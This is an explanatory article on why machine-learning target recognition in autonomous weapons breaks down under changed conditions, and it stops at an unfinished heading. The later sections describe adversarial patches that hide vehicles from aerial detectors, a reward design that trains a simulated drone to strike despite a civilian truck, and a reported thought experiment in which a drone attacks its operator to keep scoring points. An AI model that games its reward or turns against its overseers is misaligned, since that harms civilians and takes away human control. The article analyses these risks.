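# Brittleness and cascading failure in machine-learning systems that select their own targets

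## What it means for a machine to select its own target

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. Navies have had simple ones for decades, in guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Engineers wrote by hand the rules those guns use to recognise targets, but developers now increasingly use machine learning, in which software fits its own rules to examples. Learned software can recognise things that nobody could describe in a rule, such as a half-hidden vehicle in snow. It can also fail suddenly in conditions that look ordinary to a person, and when several machines share software or exchange information, one failure can lead to more. Militaries publish little about their own failures, so much of the evidence comes from robotaxis, aircraft and automated markets, which have shown versions of both problems.

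### Two definitions

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, noted that the revision kept the 2012 definition. Because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, a weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator watches it and can override it. Engineers call this arrangement supervised operation.

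The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. According to the ICRC, the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The weapon compares sensor data with a general description of a target and applies force when they match.

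The two cores are nearly the same. The Pentagon's test is whether an operator has to act again after activation, while the ICRC puts the stress on what the user knows at launch. The larger gap is in scope. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes mines and cyber capabilities, whereas the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a mine also goes off without anyone choosing the victim. (The directive also sets approval and testing duties, and the ICRC proposes legal limits, but neither affects which weapons fall under the definition.)

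Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapon" means, and that the definitions need an update. The verb "select" causes some of the confusion. Commanders nearly always specify the kind of object they want hit, and a machine selects its own target when it determines which individual object fits that description.

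### The Swedish demonstration

In January 2026 the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors and the AI company Scaleout Systems demonstrated a weapon of this kind in Sweden. It was a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a person pressed a button to start the system. The drone then searched for about 200 seconds, located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and struck it. The mission took under 320 seconds. A pilot stood by as a failsafe but did not have to intervene.

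People had nevertheless decided a good deal in advance. They had set the mission's parameters, which called for an armoured engineering vehicle, and the full headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) refers to a map that a human had drawn. They left the machine to find such a vehicle and commit to that one, which both definitions cover.

The evidence is thin, though, and comes from a demonstration that the makers staged. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone completed the mission without needing communication, and treats this as support for Scaleout's claim that the system can withstand electronic warfare. But the report mentions no attempt to jam the drone. No NATO procurement order or combat use had followed by the time of the report.

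### Three systems that look similar

With a remotely piloted drone, a pilot watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon. The aircraft may hold its altitude or fly home automatically, but these functions don't select targets.

Target-recommending tools are harder to tell apart from autonomous weapons, because the two can contain the same recognition software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) classes these tools as decision support and treats them separately from weapons. One of its examples is Palantir's MetaConstellation, a software platform that combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Learned models pick out vehicles and structures in these feeds, and the platform can alert people when conditions they specified are met. A person still decides how to respond. The paper argues, rightly in this case, that criticisms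 of one type of system often don't apply to another. A common worry about a recommending tool is that its user will trust it too readily, but an autonomous weapon may have no user at that step.

Some drones home in on a target that a person chose. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* describes, from the maker's account, an American test in which one operator assigned objectives to three drones, which flew autonomously to three separate targets and hit them.

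This last boundary is easy to cross by accident. Suppose a homing drone loses its link, and then loses sight of the truck that its operator marked. It is still homing if it searches for that truck, but it has begun to select if it accepts any similar one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that lost communications would not lead the weapon to pick new targets. The 2023 version addresses the problem by exempting semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.

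### Written rules and learned ones

A weapon can select its own targets without any machine learning. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters. Engineers programmed it to attack the source of any signal that matches the stored description of a hostile radar. Nobody picks the particular radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. Its rule does not depend on context, which is a weakness because the Harpy would attack a matching transmitter beside a hospital as well as one in an empty field. But an engineer can read the rule and predict which signals will trigger an attack.

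No comparable rule exists for recognising an armoured engineering vehicle in a camera image, because angle, light, mud and camouflage change its appearance too much. Developers therefore collect training data, here many images in which people have marked the vehicles, and fit a neural network to them. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training begins with weights that give useless answers. The training program compares each answer with the correct label, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The finished network may contain millions of weights, and none of them is a description of a vehicle that an engineer could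 check.

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error instead of from correct labels. It tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. Training then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers use this method for tasks that unfold over many steps, such as manoeuvring, where it is hard to label each step as right or wrong. A learned controller is software that has learned, either from data or by trial and error, how to map sensor data to actions. Wood and colleagues describe the same change in decision-support tools, which began in the 1970s with intricate hand-built decision trees and have moved toward training on data.

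### From sensor to strike

Between the camera and the explosion lie seven steps, and each one works only with what the step before has passed on.

Sensing turns the scene into numbers. A camera, for example, produces many grids of brightness values per second. This step is mostly conventional engineering. If glare, fog or a tree hides something from the sensor, the later steps receive no data about it.

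Detection draws boxes around the parts of the image that seem to contain an object of interest and passes on only those boxes. If the detector misses a person standing beside the vehicle, later steps that work from the boxes will not account for that person.

Classification gives each box a label and a score. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes the screen in a Scaleout demonstration, where the designation of a military vehicle appeared next to a probability of 89% before the weapon fired automatically. If the network is well calibrated, about 89 of every 100 objects that get this label and score are that vehicle, and 11 are something else. However, developers measure calibration on data they already have. In an unfamiliar scene, the network will still produce a percentage, and it may be high. Developers have handed detection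 and classification over to learning more thoroughly than the other steps, and one network commonly does both in a single pass.

Tracking joins the boxes from successive images into one object with a position and a speed. Developers often combine hand-written equations of motion with a learned measure of whether two boxes look alike. The output is a list of objects. If an object is labeled wrongly early on, the label can persist for as long as the track lasts.

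Ranking puts the list in order. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports that the drone in the Swedish demonstration gave priority to the most valuable target the mission provided for. Either a priority list written by people beforehand or a learned ranking could produce this behaviour. Both can discard a lot of information. If ranking passes on only the top entry, engagement proceeds the same way whether that entry scored 89% or 55%. Any list with something on it has a top entry, even when nothing on it is a lawful target, so designers need a separate rule for when to attack nothing.

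Engagement consists of the approach and the strike, and it is the first step that nobody can undo. Guidance has traditionally used conventional control engineering, though reinforcement learning can produce it too.

Assessment establishes what the weapon hit and whether to strike again. A munition that destroys itself cannot do this, so another sensor or a person must. If a hit is wrongly judged a miss, the chain may start again with a second attack. If developers use the results in the next round of training, a strike on the wrong vehicle can enter the data as a success.

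The steps can be split across several machines. In a counter-drone demonstration by the defence company Saab, a radar detected, tracked and classified the incoming objects, a separate command system supported the decision, and remote-controlled guns fired. This layout leaves an obvious place for a person between classification and firing. On the Swedish drone, according to TecnoAndroid, a single onboard computer handled all the data.

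### Errors, brittle failures and cascades

Every recogniser makes some mistakes. A common one is the false positive, an object wrongly reported as a target. Suppose tests in snow show that a drone's software labels 2 of every 100 civilian trucks as armoured vehicles. If it mislabels 2 in 100 in service, the error rate is as expected. Each mistake may kill someone, but commanders knew the rate and could decide whether to accept it or require a second check.

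Now the snow melts, and the rate jumps to 40 in 100, though a person would find the trucks no harder to recognise against mud. This is brittleness, a sharp loss of performance after a change in conditions that a competent person would handle. The cause here is distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers trained or tested the system on and the data it meets in use. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, told TecnoAndroid that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. Software may cope with a good deal of shift, but test results from the snow do not show how the system will perform in mud. Approval therefore normally covers only stated operating conditions, meaning the places, times, weather, targets and opponents for which someone has judged the system fit.

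A failure cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes others. It can stay inside one machine, as when a wrong label puts a truck at the top of the ranking and the ranking sends the drone toward it. It can also spread to other machines. If the drone reports an "armoured vehicle" to four others and they accept the report, all five converge on a truck that only one of them has observed. The first mistake could be one of the ordinary 2 in 100, so a cascade can start without a brittle component. A brittle failure in an isolated machine may also cause no further failures.

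In a common-cause failure, several machines fail together because they share a flaw, a data source or a service. This can look like a cascade from outside, but nothing passes from one machine to the next. Suppose three drones each have a 2 in 100 chance of mislabeling a truck, and all three must agree before any of them attacks. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislabel the same truck is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. If they run the same network and see the truck from similar angles, they will tend to make the same mistake. The chance may then be close to 2 in 100, the same as for one drone, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right.

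To address distribution shift, Scaleout has devices in the field share selected updates with a computer at platoon or company level, which retrains the model on the combined information and sends new versions back to the front. Hellander told TecnoAndroid that he wants several new versions within a single day or operation. Retraining this often could correct the mud problem quickly. But if the retraining went wrong, every device would get the same new flaw, and there would have been little time to test the new version.

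How far a fault spreads before someone stops it depends on how tightly the system's parts are coupled. Two parts are tightly coupled when the link between them is so fast or direct that a fault in one reaches the other before anyone can intervene. Software passes a label from classification to ranking in a fraction of a second, too fast for a supervisor to step in. After the Swedish drone's search ended, the standby pilot had about two minutes at most to intervene. Designers can loosen some links. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, which Tom's Hardware also describes, Scaleout cut the connection to one of two ground computers. The isolated computer kept detecting objects, stored its results and sent them once the link returned. During the outage, however, nobody could have sent it a correction over that network.

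## How target recognition fails when conditions change

In the earlier example, the drone mislabeled 2% of civilian trucks in snow and 40% in mud. The developers could have tested the software on a million more trucks in snow without learning the error rate in mud, because a test result is an average over only the images tested.

### What an average error leaves out

Suppose developers sort every image the drone could meet into conditions, such as snow, mud or fog, and write e(c) for the software's error rate in condition c. Let P(c) be the share of their training and test images that show condition c, and Q(c) the share in the field. Then:

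Expected error in testing = sum over all c of P(c) × e(c)

Expected error in the field = sum over all c of Q(c) × e(c)

The software has the same error rate, e(c), under each condition c in testing and in the field, so the expected errors differ only because the conditions occur in different proportions. If e(snow) is 2%, e(mud) is 40%, and the test images are 99% snow and 1% mud, the expected test error is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%. If the field images are 10% snow and 90% mud, the expected field error is 36.2%. If the test images show no mud, the test result would be the same whether e(mud) was 2% or 100%.

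Testing on more images from the same distribution, P, does not show how often the system will err when conditions change. With 10,000 images, developers can estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but that margin only accounts for random variation in which images were drawn from P.

The field error can exceed the test error by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of images. If conditions barely change, the distance is close to zero, so the field error can be only slightly higher than the test error. In the snow example the distance is 0.89, so the field error could be as high as 91%, a limit too loose to help a commander. Nobody can calculate the distance in advance without knowing what the field will look like.

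Predicting how well target recognition will work in new conditions is especially hard in war. A report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), covered in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, warned that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and verify a system.

### The Air Force test of 2021

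The best-known military example is an experimental target-recognition program described by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his account (the story appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest of 13 December 2021, *Ukraine defense*). The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

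On Simpson's figures, the program's confidence was 65 percentage points too high, and he found this more worrying than the low accuracy.

The figures are rough because they come from a spoken remark, and Defense One gives no sample size or definition of a correct answer. Simpson's wording also leaves it unclear whether 90% was the program's average score or the share of its answers in which it was confident. A 2026 article in Air Force Times repeated the 25% as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test.

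The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that brittleness arises when developers train models on too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians, but it is harder for an air force to photograph another country's missiles from every side.

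### Recognising a vehicle by the ground around it

More recent experiments have changed one thing at a time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied vehicle recognition with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. For over 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. Modern networks classify about 99% of the images correctly.

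Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network that he trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Each vehicle type appeared on different patches of ground, and the same patches appeared in the training and test images, so the network could learn to recognize the ground instead of the vehicle.

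This shows that the background is enough to get a good score. It doesn't prove that an ordinary network, which receives the whole image, uses the background. But Shaya also cites an earlier experiment in which Belloni and colleagues took a network trained on whole images and tested it on images with the ground removed. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%.

A newer and much larger collection, which *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced, covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained networks on two simple kinds, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory sites, city streets and woodland:

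| What the network received | Accuracy on new images of the training terrain | Accuracy on new terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network that received only the vehicle did 8 points better on new terrain than the one that also received the background. The second network had learned to associate certain vehicles with certain ground, so the background became misleading when the ground changed.

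But the background explains only part of the drop, since accuracy on cut-outs of the vehicle still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Shaya's cut-outs were 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle measured about 45, so they still included some ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* is also a preprint by one author, and it tests recognition software outside any weapon. Still, its result for whole images agrees with the dataset's official scores, which range from 12.9% to 33.6% for networks that work from ordinary radar images. According to *ATRNet-STAR*, scores are also low because clutter changes the radar features of the target itself.

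### Viewing angle, sensor and heat

Shaya also tested the effect of viewing angle. A radar's depression angle is how steeply it points down, and the newer collection includes images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. He trained networks on images from some of these angles and tested them on images from the others, always with 230 images per vehicle type so that no network had more data than another.

Networks trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate on new images from that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. On images taken at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0%, while one trained at 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%, because half of its training images came from the less useful angle.

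In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of most vehicle types at the test angle but left out a few. The network was less accurate on those few than when it had been trained on no types at that angle. With a gap of 45 degrees, its accuracy on them fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and it assigned most of their images to types it had been trained on at that angle.

Military training data is likely to show some vehicles from far fewer angles than others. An army can photograph its own vehicles from every angle but may have only a few overhead pictures of a rare enemy launcher. The network could then label the launcher as something more common in its training data. It could also mislabel an unusual civilian vehicle, which would be worse if the system then attacked it.

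Some sensor changes do less harm. *ATRNet-STAR* found that the imaging angle mattered more than the radar's frequency band or polarization (the orientation of its waves), and that the better networks handled changes in band and polarization very well. This is consistent with the change of angle having done much of the damage in Simpson's test, although his sensors may not have been radars.

Infrared cameras record heat, so the same truck looks different depending on whether its engine has been running and how warm the day was. Developers often start with a network trained on colour photographs and then adjust it for infrared images. According to *WiSE-OD* (2025), this gives strong results on images similar to the training data but often makes the network less robust on others.

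*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes vehicle detectors trained on three collections of infrared drone images and tested on two others. Their scores are in mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds vehicles without raising false alarms. The detectors scored 50.8 on the collection that resembled the training images and 25.6 on the other. The images in that second collection came from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres, while most of the training images came from drones at 80 to 120 metres.

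Eker and colleagues then used an image generator to turn colour photographs from each new collection into artificial infrared images and added these to the training data. The scores rose to 60.1 and 38.4. Varying the generator's instructions added another 3.3 points on the harder collection. Training on real infrared images from the new collections worked better. The method also needs colour photographs of the new setting, which an army may not have for ground it has never flown over.

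### Light, weather and camouflage

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested rescue software that finds missing people in drone images. An autonomous weapon also has to detect people, if only to avoid hitting them. The researchers simulated nine conditions, including rain, smoke, dust and failing light, on two sets of clear daytime images. They then measured recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds.

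The three detectors had quite different designs. On one of the two sets, none of them lost more than 11% of its recall in simulated rain. In simulated low light, recall fell to zero for all three detectors on both sets. The darkest setting left about a twentieth of the original light, which the paper describes as a dim dusk. On 300 real night photographs, the software found 2 of 759 people.

Some results are difficult to predict, though a person might guess that dim light is harder for a detector than rain. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast almost equally, but one detector found 39% of the people through the smoke and 6% through the dust. An officer who saw the smoke result and checked that the dust was no thicker might approve the system for conditions in which it barely works.

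Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried to repair the low-light failure by training the detectors on moderately dark images. This recovered between 6 and 19 percentage points of recall at the darkest setting, but it made some detectors worse in other conditions and did not improve results on the real night photographs. The study is small, with two authors at a high school and one main training run for each detector and dataset. They saw the same collapse when they repeated the low-light test with other training runs.

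Published figures for systems in military use are rare, but Air Force Times gives some for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, which recommends targets to people. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The article gives no figure for analysts in the same conditions, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to brittleness and how much to conditions that would also have impaired human analysts.

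The target can change too. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. He thought it would do well in a large offensive, when vehicles are in the open. His operators still give the command for every strike.

### Whether larger models have narrowed the gap

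Shaya tested whether training networks on more data reduces these problems. He used SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar, meaning a network trained on a broad collection of data (here about 180,000 radar images) so that others could adapt it to particular tasks. He compared it with ConvNeXt, a standard network initially trained on ordinary photographs.

On familiar terrain, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt were about equally accurate. But SARATR-X depended more on the background. When Shaya removed the vehicles from the images, it still named them correctly 4 to 6 points more often than ConvNeXt did. On new terrain, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt 22.8%. The dataset's official results reverse that order, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and ConvNeXt at 16.5%. The ranking therefore depends on how the models are trained, but both fail badly in either case. Shaya suggests that training on radar images may teach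 a network a lot about the texture of terrain, but he has not tested this.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions was still wide in 2026. It is still unclear whether larger networks alone would close it, because Shaya compared two kinds of early training, not small and large networks of the same design. Large models have helped indirectly, as with the image generator that Eker and colleagues used. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models often marked civilians and a school as targets in simulated tasks, though these tasks did not measure a fielded weapon.

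### Why confidence can stay high

A program can be wrong three times out of four and still report 90% confidence, often because of the way a network calculates its percentages. In a common design, the network gives each of its possible labels a raw score. A formula called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the percentages add up to 100.

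Suppose a network has three labels and gives an image raw scores of 6 for armoured vehicle, 3 for truck and 1 for car. Softmax turns these into about 95%, 5% and 1%. Raw scores of 3, 0 and −2 would give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The 95% therefore means only that the image matches "armoured vehicle" much better than "truck" or "car", and it may match all three poorly.

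Now show this network a playground climbing frame. It has no label for one, and the percentages must still add up to 100. If the metal bars happen to resemble an armoured vehicle slightly more than a truck or a car, the network may report an armoured vehicle with high confidence. Adding a label for "none of these" helps only if the training images for that label include things like climbing frames. (Developers can also add separate software to flag unfamiliar images.)

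Requiring a minimum score before firing is therefore weak protection in new conditions. If the 90% in Simpson's account was the program's average score, a minimum of 85% would have let many of its wrong answers through.

Scores can also fall too low. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set each detector's minimum score on clear images and left it there, as a team in the field would have to. In low light, scores fell below that minimum and the detectors reported nobody, so an image full of people produced the same output as an empty one. Someone watching the screen can spot a box in the wrong place but gets no sign that a box is missing.

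### When targets are rare

A detector can also become unreliable without any change in how things look. Take one that finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects, and suppose that both rates hold in the field. Let p be the share of objects that are targets. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are right is:

0.95 × p ÷ (0.95 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

Suppose the drone examines 100,000 objects and one in 1,000 is a target. It finds 95 of the 100 targets, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Of its 1,094 alarms, 95 are right, or about 9%. If each alarm led to a strike, about ten of every eleven strikes would hit something that was not a target.

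Now suppose that one object in ten is a target, as might happen if the drone searches an armoured column. The detector finds 9,500 of the 10,000 targets and flags 900 of the 90,000 other objects, so about 91% of its alarms are right. It is equally good in both places, but the number of other objects it could mistake for a target has changed.

The operating conditions for which a weapon is approved should therefore include the number of harmless objects. When one object in 1,000 is a target, nine in ten alarms will be right only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about 1 in 9,500 of the other objects. Testers would need tens of thousands of harmless objects to measure a rate that low, but the collections that researchers use often contain none. Every image in the two radar collections that Shaya used shows a type of vehicle the network is meant to recognise, so a network could get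 99% of the images right and still raise an alarm at every shed.

Confidence scores also become misleading when targets are rarer than they were in the calibration images. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on a set of images, half of which show a target, so that a score of 89% is correct 89% of the time. If the detector is then used where only one object in 1,000 is a target, the same score is correct less than 1% of the time, even if targets and other objects look the same as before.

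If conditions also change, the effects combine. Suppose a new background raises the share of non-targets wrongly flagged from 1% to 5%. In the armoured column, 68% of alarms would still be correct. Where only one object in 1,000 is a target, the share of correct alarms would fall from 9% to about 2%.

### Images altered to cause an error

The failures described so far happen without anyone trying to fool the detector, but in war the people it is looking for have strong reasons to try. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed to make a network mislabel it. If f(x) is the network's label for image x, the attacker wants a change d, within some size limit, that makes f(x + d) a wrong label.

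The change can be too small for a person to notice. An image contains hundreds of thousands of pixels, and altering any one of them slightly moves the network's raw scores by a tiny amount. If all the alterations push the scores in the same direction, their total effect can be large enough to change the label. Such images are extremely unlikely to turn up by chance, so they add almost nothing to the average error in a test. An attacker does not need them to be common. (For some networks, mathematicians can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label.)

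An attacker can alter the scene in front of a drone's camera, even though they usually can't edit the image inside the drone. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers slightly changed a 35 mph speed-limit sign with tape, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In another, software identified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

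Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the altered object has to fool the detector from different distances and angles and in different light. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed printed patterns to hide vehicles from a detector that works on images taken from above. In digital tests, the best arrangement of patterns cut the detector's score for whether an object was present by about 86% on average. A different arrangement worked best outdoors, where it cut the score by 66% to 80%.

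That is enough to make many detectors miss a vehicle, but Woo and Lee tested under conditions that favoured the attack. They had full knowledge of the network they attacked, YOLOv3, which is an older detector. Their results are close to the worst case for that network and don't show how well the patterns would work against a detector the attacker could not examine.

In *AI and International Security*, UNIDIR researcher Ioana Puscas classifies brittleness as a safety risk, which nobody intends, and attacks on what a system learns or how it acts as a security risk. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since more varied training images may help a system recognize a muddy vehicle but won't stop an opponent who adapts to each new version. It is harder to apply in the field. If a drone flies past a vehicle with a strange pattern on its roof, the drone's crew may have no way to tell whether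 someone designed the pattern to fool the detector or the detector had never been trained on that paint.

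## How learned decisions go wrong over a sequence of actions

Each action a controller takes changes where the machine is and what its sensors pick up, so one mistake can affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier that mislabels one image has no influence on the next image it receives. If a drone turns slightly too far left, its next camera image is taken from slightly too far left, and its developers may have no training images from there. A controller can therefore cause its own distribution shift, even when the weather, the ground and the enemy are just as they were in training.

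### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, developers record an expert doing a task and train a controller to copy the expert's action in each situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from the controller's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0, if it goes perfectly, and 1, if it fails completely. Let ε be the controller's average error rate, meaning how often its action differs from the expert's in the situations that the expert gets into. Until its first mistake, the controller has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations like those in its training data. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε(t), the error rate at that step. After the mistake, the controller may be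 somewhere the expert never went, and the training data provide no information about how it will act there. In the worst case it fails at every remaining step, which costs at most T. Adding this up over all the steps gives:

Extra cost ≤ sum over all t of ε(t) × T = (T × ε) × T = T²ε

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 units of extra cost. If each mistake cost one unit and had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps would double that extra cost to 0.2 and quadruple the bound to 40.

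The bound describes the worst case, in which the controller makes all its mistakes at the first step, with a 10% chance of going wrong there and losing all 100 steps. If the mistakes were spread evenly and the controller never recovered, the extra cost would be about 5. But Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the cost grows with T², so no bound with slower growth can hold for every task.

### Training a controller to recover

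*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) demonstrated the problem in a racing game whose track floats in space. A person steered a kart around the track, and a controller learned to copy the steering from the images on the screen. Recording more laps did not reduce how often the controller fell off. The laps were all very similar, so they contained few examples of how to get back from the edge.

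Their remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples from the situations that the controller itself gets into:

1. The expert does the task, and developers train a first controller on the recording.
2. The controller does the task, mistakes included, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches.
3. Developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new controller on the whole collection.
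4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the controller that performs best in a separate test.

DAgger trained on one lap of driving per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off the track. A controller trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and its demonstrations included no examples of getting over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's controllers reached those positions during training and learned to get over the obstacles from there.

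DAgger helped less when a mistake had less influence on the next input. In a handwriting recognition test, the software read words one letter at a time and used its previous answer to help identify the next letter. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong answer didn't change the image of the next letter, so errors compounded less.

DAgger also has a better bound. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the controller itself reaches. The extra cost over T steps is then at most u × T × ε. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and a u of 3, the bound is 0.3. It holds only after enough rounds of training, and the number of rounds needed grows with the length of the task.

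The bound improves only if the expert could have recovered from the mistake. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. A drone that drifts off course can usually turn back, but no later action can undo a detonation. DAgger can therefore help more with the flight to the target than with the decision to strike. It also requires developers to let a poor controller act during training, so they must train an armed machine in a simulator or on a range without live weapons.

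### Later results on long tasks

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that researchers had for years been too pessimistic in taking the T² bound as a sign that pure imitation was a poor choice for long tasks. They studied training with the logarithmic loss, −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the expert's action. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.01 if p is 99% and 4.6 if p is 1%.

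Foster and colleagues proved that the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T, even without DAgger's extra rounds, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the same network acts at every step, and that network can represent what the expert does. This doesn't contradict the older bound, which takes the error rate as given, because they calculated how much error remains after training on a certain number of complete demonstrations. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

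A network that chooses between left and right can often match the expert exactly, but one that has to produce a steering angle or throttle setting will nearly always miss by a little. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such errors can grow exponentially. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10% at each step reaches about 14 metres after 100 steps.

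Their result applies even to some stable systems, which settle down by themselves after a disturbance. The imitator's corrections can destabilise such a system, because the demonstrations it learned from don't show how the system responds to other actions. On a simulated system that the researchers built to be hard, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned controllers.

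This too is a worst case, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues used had continuous actions but did not show the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulations that errors grew less when the controller chose four or eight actions at a time and carried them out before choosing again, a method called action chunking. They also proved that demonstrations covering a wide enough spread of situations help. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), such variety matters because training on an expert's runs only ensures that the controller matches the expert close to those runs.

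### A reward that leaves something out

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward instead of recording an expert, and they may leave out something they wanted (reward misspecification). Training then makes the controller better at earning the reward, regardless of how that affects what they left out.

Suppose a simulated drone earns 100 points for destroying an armoured vehicle and loses one point for each second of flight. It reaches the vehicle after 60 seconds, just as a civilian truck is passing. Striking immediately earns a net 40 points, while waiting 30 seconds for the truck to leave earns 10. The reward does not account for the truck, so training favours the immediate strike.

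Designers who notice this can add a penalty for hitting the truck, but they have to choose how large to make it. If an immediate strike would hit the truck half the time, a penalty of 50 points lowers the strike's average score by 25. That leaves 15 points, still more than waiting earns. Waiting becomes the better choice only when the penalty is above 60. The designers would also have to set penalties for ambulances, power lines, surrendering soldiers and everything else that matters near a target.

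The score won't reveal the mistake, because a controller that exploits a faulty reward scores well. Someone has to watch what it does.

In 2023 a story spread about a thought experiment, not an actual test, in which a US Air Force drone attacked its operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points.

### A goal that matched the reward only in training

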